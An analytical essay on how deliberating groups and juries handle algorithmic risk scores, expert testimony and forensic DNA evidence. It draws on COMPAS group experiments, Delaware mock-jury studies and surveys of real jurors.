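In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, groups followed COMPAS's predictions more often than people working alone did, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Each prediction stayed on the screen while people talked, so nobody could forget it. In two studies of expert testimony, by contrast, discussion seems to have weakened the influence of statistical evidence compared with a clinician's opinion.

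### Six defendants and a chatroom

Chiang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. In a first session, participants predicted without help whether each of eight defendants would reoffend within two years. A few days later, 326 of them took part in the main experiment. They first practised on eight defendants, and each time they saw COMPAS's prediction, gave their own and then learned whether the defendant had reoffended. COMPAS was right about five of the eight, and participants were right 63 per cent of the time on average, almost the same rate. A summary page then showed them how they and the program had done. This feedback, which jurors rarely get, gave them good reason to think before the real task that the program was fallible and no better than they were.

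Six test cases followed. Each gave eight facts about a real defendant from Broward County, Florida, including age, race, criminal record and current charge, along with COMPAS's yes-or-no prediction. Participants worked either alone or in groups of three. Group members discussed each case in a text chat under animal avatars and had to agree on an answer before moving on. Participants earned a dollar for taking part, plus 40 cents for each correct prediction.

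The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, but anyone who waited more than five minutes for partners worked alone instead. This accounts for 22 of the 93 individuals. Some group members dropped out, and the software removed others who had done nothing for two minutes, so 43 of the 92 groups had only two people. During practice, individuals and group members had performed similarly and relied on COMPAS to a similar degree, which makes it less likely that the two conditions ended up with different kinds of people.

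The test cases were hard. In a pilot study, people who didn't see COMPAS's predictions judged only 47.5 per cent of the cases correctly, slightly worse than chance. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* reports that in Dressel and Farid's 2018 study, lay people were right about 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. People who do badly on their own have more reason to rely on a program, so easier cases might have produced less deference.

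### More agreement without better judgment

The main results were:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are too large to put down to chance easily, but the difference in accuracy is not.

Groups were no better than individuals at telling when COMPAS was wrong. Individuals followed it in 63 per cent of the cases where it was right and 53 per cent where it was wrong, a gap of ten points. Groups followed it in 76 and 68 per cent of those cases, a gap of eight. The gap should have been larger for groups if discussion had helped people spot the program's mistakes.

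This also explains why accuracy hardly changed. In 100 cases like those in the test pool, COMPAS would be right about 57 times and wrong about 43. Following 13 per cent more of the correct predictions gives a group about seven more right answers, while following 15 per cent more of the wrong predictions adds six or seven wrong answers. A group that copied COMPAS every time would have been right in about 57 per cent of cases, almost exactly as often as the real groups.

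The same increases in reliance would have helped if COMPAS had been more accurate. Had it been right 90 times in 100, groups would have gained about twelve right answers and lost one or two. The experiment therefore shows that these groups deferred more without becoming more selective, not that groups use algorithms badly in general. Deferring more in this way is harmless or even useful when the program is good, but risky when nobody knows how good it is.

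Discussion didn't help people understand the program either. Afterwards, Chiang and colleagues asked everyone how strongly each of the eight facts influenced COMPAS's predictions and compared the answers with the real relationships. The average correlation was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Both were close to guessing, and the difference was not significant.

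### Confidence, race and credit

Groups looked better on one measure of confidence. Group members who correctly rejected a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.81 for people working alone. Chiang and colleagues take this as a sign that groups don't trust the program blindly.

The result only just reached significance, and confidence did not differ significantly between groups and individuals over all the cases. A less flattering explanation might be that groups were more confident because they gave up on their weaker objections, including some that were correct. An individual can reject a prediction on a hunch, but a group can reject it only if every member ends up agreeing, which probably happens most often when someone has a strong objection.

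Groups' accuracy also differed less between Black and white defendants. Individuals' predictions were correct for 48 per cent of Black defendants and 62 per cent of white defendants, while groups' predictions were correct for 57 and 59 per cent. In the pool of test cases, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11 per cent of the white ones, so one might have expected groups that followed it more to become less fair.

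But nearly a third of the improvement came from groups doing worse than individuals on white defendants. Groups predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white defendants by eight percentage points, and individuals did so by nine, although the researchers had chosen cases in which both races reoffended at the same rate. Accuracy was the only one of seven fairness measures on which groups and individuals differed significantly. I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

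At the end, participants divided the credit or blame for each decision between themselves, the program and any partners. Chiang and colleagues adjusted the figures so that 1 meant an equal share. For correct decisions, individuals gave themselves 1.10 and COMPAS 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and COMPAS 0.96. Group members therefore split the credit with the program more evenly than individuals did, but they didn't blame it more for mistakes. The evidence for the difference in credit is weaker than it looks, because the test seems to have treated about 1,100 ratings as independent, although each person gave several and group members had made their decisions together.

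### How COMPAS entered the conversation

The chat logs suggest several ways discussion might have increased deference. One is that the software, by default, opened every chat with a message from a "risk analysis bot" stating COMPAS's prediction. People working alone saw the prediction only beside the defendant's details, while groups also saw it in the chat, in the same form as a fellow member's remark. Some of the difference between groups and individuals may come from this design choice rather than from discussion.

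Some groups discussed the bot's message straight away. One began with "I agree with the machine prediction." In other groups, members gave their own reasons first and then mentioned COMPAS as support. A few members repeated its prediction later in the chat. Chiang and colleagues suggest that others may have seen these people as defenders of the program's authority and felt some pressure to agree.

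Giving reasons didn't always improve the discussion. One participant defended COMPAS's prediction by saying that the defendant had no prior charges and was female and white. Another used the practice cases as one would hope, reminding the group that COMPAS had often been wrong and arguing that a man with four adult offences would reoffend although it predicted otherwise. Other groups never mentioned COMPAS, though its prediction may still have influenced their members.

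Groups also used COMPAS to settle disagreements. In one group of three, one member thought a defendant charged with stealing a car might reoffend but wasn't sure, and a second thought he wouldn't. The third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then offered to go along with the others. Nobody in this exchange claimed that COMPAS was right. They used it to break a tie, as people use a coin toss, but COMPAS favours the same answer about a given defendant in every group.

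An objection to the score could also succeed. In another group, one member said a case "could go either way" and noted that COMPAS predicted reoffending. Another disagreed because this was only the defendant's second offence and he had committed the first as a juvenile. The others accepted this at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow COMPAS when their members hold weak and conflicting opinions, and reject it when one member confidently disagrees.

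That seems plausible, but the examples can't establish it. Chiang and colleagues don't report how many disagreements COMPAS settled or how many objections succeeded. They also didn't ask group members for private predictions before the chat, so they can't compare each group's decision with its members' initial views.

### Testing the tie-breaking explanation

The published averages allow a rough check, which Chiang and colleagues did not make, on whether tie-breaking could account for the higher agreement. The check borrows the idea of a social decision scheme and uses the judgments of people who worked alone to estimate what group members thought before they talked.

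Suppose each group member has a 0.60 chance of initially agreeing with COMPAS, the same as an individual. A group of three can't be evenly divided, so let it follow its majority. The chance that at least two of the three agree with COMPAS is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

Both members of a pair agree with COMPAS 36 per cent of the time, both disagree with it 16 per cent of the time, and they split the remaining 48 per cent of the time. If every split pair goes with COMPAS, pairs overall follow it 84 per cent of the time. If split pairs choose at random, pairs overall follow it 60 per cent of the time, the same rate as individuals.

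There were 49 groups of three and 43 pairs, so the predicted agreement when COMPAS breaks ties is:

(49 × 0.648 + 43 × 0.84) ÷ 92 = 0.74

The same steps give predictions for over-reliance and under-reliance:

| | Individuals | Prediction if COMPAS breaks ties | Prediction if a coin breaks ties | Groups observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Over-reliance | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
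| Under-reliance | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The tie-breaking predictions come within three points of all three results, while the coin-toss predictions miss by ten or more. Groups could therefore have followed COMPAS much more than individuals did even if discussion persuaded no one that it was reliable.

The close fit proves little by itself, because the calculation assumes that members are independent and interchangeable and have the same chance of agreeing with COMPAS in every case. That chance varies across real cases. If it were 0.90 in half the cases and 0.30 in the other half, the average would still be 0.60, but pairs would split less often and the predicted agreement would fall from 0.74 to 0.67. The pilot gives some reason to worry about this variation, because in a fifth of the cases more than 80 per cent of people gave the same answer.

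Other explanations can also produce the observed figure. If the bot's message raised each member's chance of agreeing with COMPAS from 0.60 to 0.69, and split pairs decided by coin toss, groups would agree with COMPAS 73 per cent of the time, as they did.

Comparing pairs with groups of three would help to separate the two explanations. If groups use COMPAS to break ties, pairs should follow it about 84 per cent of the time and threes about 65 per cent. If the bot's message is responsible, the figures should be about 69 per cent for pairs and 77 per cent for threes. The published comparison combines both group sizes, but anyone with the original data could quickly check them separately.

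One of Chiang and colleagues' results counts against the tie-breaking explanation. They used the first session to measure how each person's predictions depended on a defendant's race and on whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in opposite directions on at least one of these. Such groups should disagree more and so need a tie-breaker more often. Most of them were probably also pairs, because a pair has to pass this test only once, while in a group of three all three pairings have to pass it. If groups used COMPAS to break ties, the highly diverse groups should have followed it more than the others did, but they followed it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the rest.

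Only 13 groups were highly diverse, and Chiang and colleagues warn against reading much into this part of their analysis. People who lean in opposite directions on race and charge may still agree on most cases, since age and criminal record also matter. Even so, the result should lower our confidence that tie-breaking is the full explanation. It also gives little reason to hope that diverse groups will catch a program's mistakes, because the diverse groups relied on COMPAS less without becoming noticeably more accurate. When they judged two defendants identical except for race, they were less likely to predict that the Black defendant would reoffend, while the other groups treated the two about equally.

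### When experts present the risk

These groups received a COMPAS prediction that no witness presented and nobody challenged. In court, a witness usually presents a risk estimate, and the other side can attack it. Daniel Krauss and Dae Lee studied discussion of that kind of evidence in 2003. Cox (2014) summarises their experiment in *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*, a doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University.

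Krauss and Lee gave undergraduates the capital case and expert testimony that Krauss and Sales had used. The students rated how dangerous the defendant was, discussed the case with other students for fifteen minutes and then rated him again. Actuarial testimony raised their ratings at first, but the ratings returned to their starting level after the discussion. Cox reports no such reversal for clinical testimony, which the students again found more influential than actuarial testimony. Discussion also led them to rate the expert as less effective, whichever kind of testimony they had heard.

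So a statistical estimate lost its influence when people discussed it, whereas Chiang and colleagues' groups followed an algorithm more than individuals did. This is perhaps partly because the students had no strong argument for preferring statistics. In the earlier experiment by Krauss and Sales, mock jurors rated clinical and actuarial testimony as equally scientific. Jurors who don't know that actuarial instruments tend to predict better can't defend the estimate on that ground. Cox also describes no comparison group that thought the case over alone, so the ratings might have returned to their starting level without discussion.

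In Cox's own experiment, participants read a summary of a capital murder, loosely based on a Texas case, with testimony from two experts. The prosecution's expert said the defendant was likely to be violent again and was a psychopath, a term for people who are callous, manipulative and without remorse. The defence's expert disagreed on both points. In one version, the prosecution's expert relied on his experience and the defence's expert used standard risk instruments. In the other, they swapped methods. Both experts had interviewed the defendant for two and a half hours, so the actuarial testimony didn't rest on instruments alone.

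All 259 participants gave a sentence and several ratings individually. The 136 undergraduates among them then met in groups of 6 to 12, tried for fifteen minutes to agree on life imprisonment or death, and answered the questions again. Their average ratings, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

| Rating | Prosecution's expert | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How psychopathic he is | Clinical | 70.2 | 74.6 |
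| How psychopathic he is | Actuarial | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Chance of future violence | Clinical | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| Chance of future violence | Actuarial | 48.4 | 50.7 |

Cox found that after discussion, students moved towards the opinion of the clinical expert, who relied on his experience, whichever side he testified for. They rated the defendant as more psychopathic than before when the prosecution used clinical testimony and the defence used actuarial testimony, and as less psychopathic when the two sides swapped methods. The gap between the two versions grew from about 5 points to more than 14.

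Cox suggests that jurors fit evidence into a story about the defendant, and that a clinician's account is easier to fit in than the results of a risk instrument. Discussion would then let them develop that story together. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody monitored the discussions, so we don't know whether the students talked about the experts.

Discussion made no significant difference to the students' estimates of the chance of future violence, which the jury has to consider in a Texas capital case. They still put it at about 50 per cent, far above the actual rate among prisoners serving life sentences for similar crimes, and Cox regards this as a gross overestimate. Votes for death rose only from 32 to 35 out of 133, as twelve students switched from life to death and nine switched the other way.

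Even the psychopathy result is less secure than its significance test suggests. The test treats each student as a separate observation, but students in the same group heard the same arguments. Each group had 6 to 12 students, so there can't have been more than about two dozen groups, and a few persuasive speakers could have moved the averages. Cox also had no comparison group of students who reconsidered the case alone.

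These studies and the COMPAS experiment don't necessarily conflict. Chiang and colleagues' participants had only one outside opinion, and it answered the exact question they had to agree on. Cox's students had two, one of which was probably easier to turn into an argument about the man himself. Perhaps groups favor whichever outside opinion makes it easiest for them to agree, which would be an algorithm's yes-or-no answer when it is the only opinion and a clinician's account when one is available. An experiment could test this by giving some groups only a COMPAS prediction, others only a clinician's opinion, and others both, with the two in conflict.

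### From a chatroom to a jury

A commitment jury differs from Chiang and colleagues' groups in several ways that could change how much it defers to a score. Their groups read eight facts instead of hearing a trial. No lawyer pointed out what COMPAS had left out, and no opposing expert questioned its accuracy. Hearing those objections might have given the groups reasons to reject a prediction, though Krauss and Sales found that adversarial challenges did not remove jurors' preference for clinical testimony.

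The question was different too, because Chiang and colleagues' participants only had to guess a fact, and a mistake in either direction cost them the same 40 cents. A commitment jury must also decide how much risk justifies confinement, and COMPAS would be a poor way to settle disagreements about that.

Jurors who can't decide also have a legal reason to vote against commitment, because the state has to prove its case. Evenly divided mock juries in criminal cases similarly tend to acquit. Chiang and colleagues' groups had no rule about what to do when in doubt, so relying on the program was an obvious way to decide.

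The software also wouldn't let participants continue until everyone in the group chose the same answer, while a jury can report that it is unable to agree. The participants were people who do small jobs online, and they had little financial reason to argue for long over 40 cents. Jurors feel pressure to finish as well, but they have more time and far more at stake.

Using a program's answer to break ties helps the program prevail much less often in a large group than in a pair. If each of twelve jurors has an independent 0.60 chance of siding with the program, the jury starts evenly divided about 18 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, settling those ties in the program's favour raises its chance of prevailing from 0.75 to 0.84. In a pair, the same tie-breaking rule raises it from 0.60 to 0.84. The jury's increase is smaller, but majority rule has already raised the program's chance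 from 0.60 to 0.75. A jury that needs a unanimous verdict may also look for a way to end a disagreement when the split is eight to four, so counting only even splits probably understates the temptation to defer to the program.

In 2013 Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed real jurors after 26 trials of men whom the state wanted to confine as sexually violent predators. According to Cox, the men's scores on the Static-99 and two other instruments did not significantly predict how dangerous the jurors thought the men were, and the researchers found no evidence that the scores had influenced the jurors. This fits Krauss and Lee's result better than Chiang and colleagues', but it can't show what deliberation did, because the researchers questioned the jurors only after the trials had ended. The jurors may have ignored the scores from the start. The men may also have had fairly similar scores,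 since the state chooses whom to bring to trial. If so, even jurors who took the scores seriously would have had little reason to rate one man as much more dangerous than another.

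## What happens when juries discuss forensic evidence

No published experiment seems to have asked mock juries to deliberate over forensic evidence from software or AI. In *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019) showed 91 people photographs, a computer model or a 3D-printed copy of a fractured skull, but the participants gave their verdicts alone. In an October 2025 mock trial, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were the jurors rather than the source of the evidence. They deliberated and acquitted a teenager whom a judge had found guilty in the real case, according to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025).

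Simulated jurors are also a doubtful substitute for people. In *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, Harrington and Stillwell tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on cases involving redacted confessions and found that the models repeatedly failed to interpret the evidence as human jurors do. Newer models might do better, but to establish that for forensic software, researchers would have to give the same trial to human juries, and nobody seems to have done that.

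The closest evidence comes from juries that discussed human witnesses. Software would change the jurors' task, because a witness who only reports a program's output may be less able to answer questions about it than an examiner who did the comparison. A program also has no manner or qualifications for jurors to judge, though they may judge it by those of the witness who presents it.

### Two hairs and sixty juries

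The most informative experiment concerns mitochondrial DNA, a short stretch of genetic material outside the cell nucleus. People inherit it only from their mothers, so they share it with their siblings and other maternal relatives. Laboratories usually test nuclear DNA, which identifies people much more precisely, but they can often get mitochondrial DNA from a few hairs.

For *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) recruited 480 people who had come to a Delaware courthouse for jury duty and weren't needed that day. In juries of eight, they watched a 70-minute filmed trial and deliberated until they reached a unanimous verdict or gave up. In the filmed case, a masked man had robbed a bank and thrown away his sweatshirt, and two hairs in its hood had the same mitochondrial DNA as the defendant. The researchers based the film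 on a real Connecticut case but made the other evidence more ambiguous, so the verdict depended heavily on the DNA match.

*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) describes in detail how the experts disagreed about how many other men could have left the hairs. The FBI's analyst testified that one in 5,072 white men would match, or six men in the area. The defence expert replied that one person can carry two slightly different versions of mitochondrial DNA, a condition called heteroplasmy. Because of this, the FBI doesn't rule out a man whose DNA differs from the sample at a single point. She found nine of these near matches in the FBI's database. Counting them raised the figure to ten in 5,072, or about 57 men in the area.

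Before discussion, 48 per cent of jurors favoured conviction, 34 per cent favoured acquittal and the rest were unsure. After discussion, 20 of the 60 juries convicted, 26 acquitted and 14 couldn't agree. This shift towards acquittal would be expected from the leniency asymmetry, so it doesn't show that the juries had found a fault in the DNA evidence.

### Facts improved and reasoning about probability did not

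Jurors answered eight factual questions about mitochondrial DNA before and after they deliberated. Their average score rose only from 5.6 to 5.8, although 77 per cent said deliberation had helped them understand the expert evidence. A juror's education made more difference to the score than deliberation did.

The averages hide some larger changes, including one on a probability question outside the eight-item test:

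| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A match means the same sequence in two samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| Analysts compare about 600 base pairs, the units of DNA (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A person's mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| Mitochondria are inside the cell nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
| The match is irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
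| The match shows about a 1% chance that someone else did it (false) | 43% | 32% |

Jurors improved most on facts that one of them could remember and tell the others. Some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice, since no juror answered them twice without deliberating.

Jurors easily avoided a trap set by the researchers. The defendant had a half-brother in the area who shared his father but not his mother, so the half-brother's mitochondrial DNA should have been different. No expert or lawyer pointed this out. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, analysed the recorded deliberations and found that all but three juries mentioned the half-brother. One juror explained, "I eliminated the brother because they don't have the same mother." Other jurors readily accepted this kind of explanation, and 90 per cent of jurors answered correctly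 afterwards. But most already knew the rule about inheritance before they deliberated, so there may have been few mistakes left to correct.

Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy. The prosecutor argued that it didn't matter because the defendant didn't have it. This was wrong, because the FBI's rule would have kept every near match on the list of possible sources, whatever the defendant's own DNA looked like. The defence expert had explained this, and 65 per cent of jurors answered correctly after deliberating. Yet in several juries someone repeated the prosecutor's argument and others agreed. One juror replied "Right" when another said the point "washes away a lot of the defense case".

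A contrary expert had given these jurors the correct answer, but they still repeated the wrong one. The difference may be that anyone can explain the half-brother in a sentence, but explaining the near matches takes several steps and an unfamiliar word.

The statement about a 1 per cent chance is a version of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an innocent man would match with the chance that a matching man is innocent. Kaye and colleagues compare it to assuming that if 99 per cent of Peruvians speak Spanish, 99 per cent of Spanish speakers are Peruvian. If six men match and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that someone other than the defendant left the hairs is five in six, or 83 per cent. With 57 matching men, it is 98 per cent.

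The prosecutor and his expert deliberately avoided this mistake in the film, so the jurors didn't get it from them. After discussion, fewer jurors rejected the statement. Dann and colleagues point out that some who accepted it may have reasoned correctly. For example, a juror who found the rest of the evidence evenly balanced and put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 per cent would rightly put the chance of innocence at about 1 per cent. But more juries acquitted than convicted, so a growing belief in guilt doesn't easily explain the change. Discussion probably spread the mistake in at least some juries.

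The defence lawyer encouraged the opposite mistake by arguing that the match was irrelevant because dozens of other men might also match. But even the defence's figure narrowed the possible sources from roughly 29,000 white men in the area to 57. About half the jurors rejected this argument before deliberating, and the same share did afterwards.

Kaye and colleagues concluded that jurors made more mistakes favouring the defence than the prosecution, and that the FBI's figures had not overwhelmed them. This comparison depends partly on how many jurors had a good reason to accept the 1 per cent statement. Before discussion, 48 per cent accepted it, while at most 39 per cent accepted that the match was irrelevant.

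### What jurors said about the match

In 36 of the 60 juries, at least one juror combined the match with the rest of the evidence. One juror argued that age, build, a facial scar and the defendant's sudden supply of cash could narrow the 57 men to one. This argument is a good answer to the claim that the match was irrelevant. Sixteen of these 36 juries convicted, compared with four of the other 24.

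The argument may not have caused the convictions. Jurors who already favoured conviction were perhaps more likely to make it. The juries that heard it also deliberated for longer, 45 minutes on average compared with 30 for the others, so they had more time to raise any kind of argument.

Before the trial, 94 per cent of jurors rated DNA evidence in general as very or extremely reliable, but after deliberation only 35 per cent said the same about the mitochondrial DNA evidence in this case. Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, warns that jurors tend to treat AI outputs as factual. The Delaware result gives some hope that jurors can lower their trust in an impressive technology when they learn its limits.

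That hope is limited because both experts agreed that mitochondrial DNA is less precise than nuclear DNA, and nearly nine in ten jurors understood this before they deliberated. Jurors who hear about a face match may have no similar comparison unless a witness offers one. The researchers asked about the reliability of the mitochondrial DNA evidence only after deliberation, so the testimony alone may have lowered the ratings.

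Jurors who understood mitochondrial DNA better thought the defendant more likely to be guilty. Those who wrote nothing correct when asked to define it put the chance that he was the robber at 55 per cent on average, while those who made at least two correct statements put it at 74 per cent. This may be because better educated jurors were more willing to believe the prosecution. Still, if the evidence is sound, jurors who understand it should find it persuasive, so we can't measure how well a jury corrects mistakes by how sceptical it becomes.

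### Notes, questions and checklists

Dann and colleagues also tested whether practical aids could improve jurors' understanding. They assigned ten juries to each of six conditions. These were the average scores on the eight factual questions:

| What jurors could use | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| No aids | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and written questions to experts | 5.51 | 5.73 |
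| Notes and a checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and a notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All of these | 5.60 | 6.14 |

After deliberation, jurors with a checklist, a notebook or all the aids did significantly better than those who could only take notes. But none of the groups with aids did significantly better than the group without any. The aids look useful partly because the scores of jurors who could only take notes fell, and there is no obvious reason why taking notes should reduce understanding. Dann and colleagues reasonably conclude that the benefits may be modest.

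The jurors liked the aids more than their scores would suggest. Some 88 per cent of those allowed to take notes did so, and most said the notes helped them remember the evidence. Jurors referred to their notes aloud 142 times while deliberating, and the researchers found only one error, a witness's surname. Notes could be more useful in a trial that lasts several days than in a 70-minute film.

The checklist had seven yes-or-no questions, from whether the match was scientifically sound to which expert's figure jurors accepted and how likely it was that the hairs came from the defendant. Most jurors said they had looked at it, but only two of the twenty juries that received it tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway. Courts probably have to do more than hand out a checklist if they want it to organise jurors' discussion.

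The notebook contained the experts' slides, a glossary, a witness list and the checklist. Jurors rarely mentioned these materials aloud, and when they did, it was mostly the slides. The benefits of the notebook and checklist appeared only after deliberation, so perhaps the materials helped jurors follow or explain points that came up in discussion. It is hard to be sure with only ten juries in each condition.

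Twenty juries could submit written questions for DNA specialists to answer in writing, and fourteen did. Ten of the 49 questions for the experts were about details of the FBI's database, such as its size and where its samples came from. Similar questions would be useful with AI evidence, because a program's accuracy can depend on the data its developers used to build and test it.

Jurors who asked questions had taken about 13 mathematics and science courses on average, compared with nine for those who could have asked but didn't. Some jurors said they didn't understand the material well enough to ask anything. Letting jurors ask questions may therefore be least useful to those who need the most help, unless the whole jury discusses the answers.

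Many proposals for AI evidence resemble these aids. Cyberjustice Laboratory lists tutorials before trial, instructions that disclose error rates, and opportunities for jurors to ask questions. The Delaware results suggest that questions alone would help little. An instruction about error rates might help more, because every juror would hear the same figure and could raise it in discussion. But the mistakes about the 1 per cent chance suggest that jurors would also need to be told what the figure doesn't mean.

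### What experts' credentials do in discussion

Both experts in Delaware had serious arguments. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) instead gave one side's expert strong research and the other's weak research. They called a verdict scientifically accurate if it agreed with the stronger expert.

All the mock jurors heard lawyers cross-examine the experts about matters such as their credentials. Half also heard a cross-examination that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's research. The researchers chose people with either a high or a low need for cognition, a measure of how inclined someone is to think deeply. Everyone gave a verdict before and after discussion, and each group had to try to reach a unanimous verdict.

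Individual jurors were more accurate if they had heard about the flaws in the research or had a high need for cognition, because these jurors were more sensitive to the difference in quality between the experts.

Groups were more likely to reach the accurate verdict when jurors who already favoured the stronger expert spent a larger share of their comments on credentials and similar matters rather than on the research. Salerno and colleagues argue that these comments made those jurors more persuasive. For example, a juror who can't convince the others that a control group matters may still persuade them by saying that the expert has studied the subject for twenty years.

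The jurors chose what to talk about, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result. The result also doesn't show that talking about credentials leads juries to the truth. Jurors who support a poor program could use the same tactic by mentioning its maker's reputation or the number of courts that have accepted it.

Discussion can also make jurors pay attention to something irrelevant. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by McKimmie and colleagues in which an expert's gender affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated.

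This is more of a concern with software, because if jurors hear nothing about how a program works or how well it performed in tests, they have little to discuss except its maker and the witness presenting it. Talking about that witness's experience might only reinforce the trust that Schweitzer's jurors already placed in experienced witnesses.

### How doubt about the police spreads

Jurors don't always voice their doubts. In Delaware, about a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that someone had contaminated the DNA evidence, but jurors rarely discussed it. When they did, they often pointed to the laboratory's precautions. The defence expert hadn't suggested contamination, so jurors who worried about it had no testimony to support them.

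Mock jurors in a federal drug conspiracy case were more willing to question an official source. In *Police talk in the jury room*, Lynch and Laguna (2024) varied whether the defendant was Black or white and analysed how groups discussed testimony by law enforcement officers. Groups discussed the testimony more sceptically when the defendant was Black, and also when at least one juror was Black. More negative discussion was associated with shifts towards acquittal.

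This doesn't prove that sceptical talk changed anyone's vote, because a group that is moving towards acquittal for another reason will probably find more to criticise in the prosecution's witnesses. But the recorded discussions suggest how it might have done so. Black jurors in particular described unfair treatment by the police, including being stopped while driving, and successfully connected it to the legal questions in the case. They gave the other jurors information that the trial hadn't supplied and explained why it mattered to the verdict.

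Few jurors could do the same for a DNA program, because hardly anyone has personal experience of one making a mistake. Face recognition may be different, because a juror who knows of a wrongful arrest could tell the others about it and ask what the police did to confirm the match in this case. That question would be useful even if the match was correct, whereas a general distrust of the police or of computers would lead jurors to doubt correct and incorrect results alike.

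Jury selection can remove the people most likely to raise such doubts. Lynch and Laguna note that courts often dismiss potential jurors for their opinions about the police or experiences with them, and that this disproportionately excludes Black and Latino people. If lawyers also removed people who had worked with forensic software or distrusted it, the remaining jurors might have less to tell one another about how it fails.

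### What opaque software takes away

In these studies, discussion worked best when a juror understood the point and could show the others why it was right. An opposing expert could supply the argument, but some jurors didn't retain it if it was hard to repeat. Software that jurors can't examine affects each of these conditions differently.

Jurors are unlikely to understand how a complex program compares faces or separates a DNA mixture. In Delaware, someone who knew school biology could explain that mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother, but no comparable rule explains a match score produced by deep learning. Jurors can still understand how a program performed in tests. Someone who knows that it wrongly matches one in twenty pairs of faces from different people can explain the risk of a false match without knowing how the program works. It is therefore important to test the program on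 material like that in the case and to tell the jury the results.

Whether jurors can demonstrate a mistake depends on the evidence. They can compare two photographs themselves, or notice that the defendant was in hospital when the camera recorded the robber, but they can't separate a DNA mixture by eye. If the program analyzing it has overstated how strongly the mixture points to the defendant, a juror who suspects this may have nothing to show the others except another program's result or an expert's criticism.

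An opposing expert may need access to the program to offer a specific criticism. The defence expert in Delaware could raise the number of possible sources from six to 57 because she knew the FBI's rule for near matches and could count the near matches in its database. If the rule and the database had been secret, she could only have warned that the FBI's figure might be too low. Jurors would have found that warning easier to dismiss and harder to use. The groups that over-relied on COMPAS had no opposing expert.

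Courts can fix secrecy more easily than complexity. A court can't make a deep learning program simple enough for jurors to follow, but it can require the prosecution to let the defence's expert test the program on samples whose source is known. If the program made mistakes, the expert could show the jury examples, which jurors could discuss without having to explain the software.

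## How far mock-jury results apply to real juries

Mock jurors know that no one will be confined or executed because of their verdict. A real jury's verdict can have those consequences, but researchers can't choose which evidence real jurors hear and can hardly ever watch them deliberate. Several teams have instead questioned real jurors after capital and commitment trials about experts' predictions of violence.

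### What capital jurors recalled

In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court let psychiatrists testify about a defendant's future dangerousness. Justice Blackmun dissented, fearing that jurors would accept such testimony uncritically. *Expert Testimony in Capital Sentencing* (2005) examined this fear using interviews with 214 jurors from 65 capital trials in South Carolina. The interviews came from the Capital Jury Project, which began questioning former capital jurors in several states in 1990.

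Jurors who said a psychiatrist or psychologist had testified for the state during sentencing were not significantly more likely to think the defendant would be violent in future. His criminal record and the seriousness of the crime significantly affected that judgment. Defence experts may have had more influence, because jurors who recalled one were more likely to think the defendant was mentally disturbed.

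Twenty-five jurors recalled testimony specifically about dangerousness and rated its importance. Only four called it very important or most important.

The main analysis recorded whether the state called an expert, but not what the expert said. Some experts may have been answering the defence's claims about mental illness rather than predicting violence. Researchers also relied on jurors to say whether an expert had testified, so forgotten experts counted as absent, which could hide a real effect. The study is therefore modest evidence against Blackmun's fear, and it can't show how jurors would respond to a computed score.

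### Texas jurors and risk scores

Texas commitment trials provide closer evidence, because the jurors hear risk scores. Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 299 jurors from 26 trials and found no link between the men's scores and how dangerous jurors thought they were. According to *Texas SVP jurors ignoring actuarial risk scores* (2013), the researchers couldn't compare scores with verdicts because 25 juries voted for commitment and the other failed to agree. They instead used jurors' ratings of how likely each man was to commit a new sexual offence within a year.

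This result seems to conflict with Scurich and Krauss's experiment, in which mock jurors who received only a score voted for commitment more often when the score was high. But those mock jurors read a summary that contained little else about the man's risk. The Texas jurors sat through a trial, usually with two experts for the state, and the score may have had little influence alongside everything else they heard.

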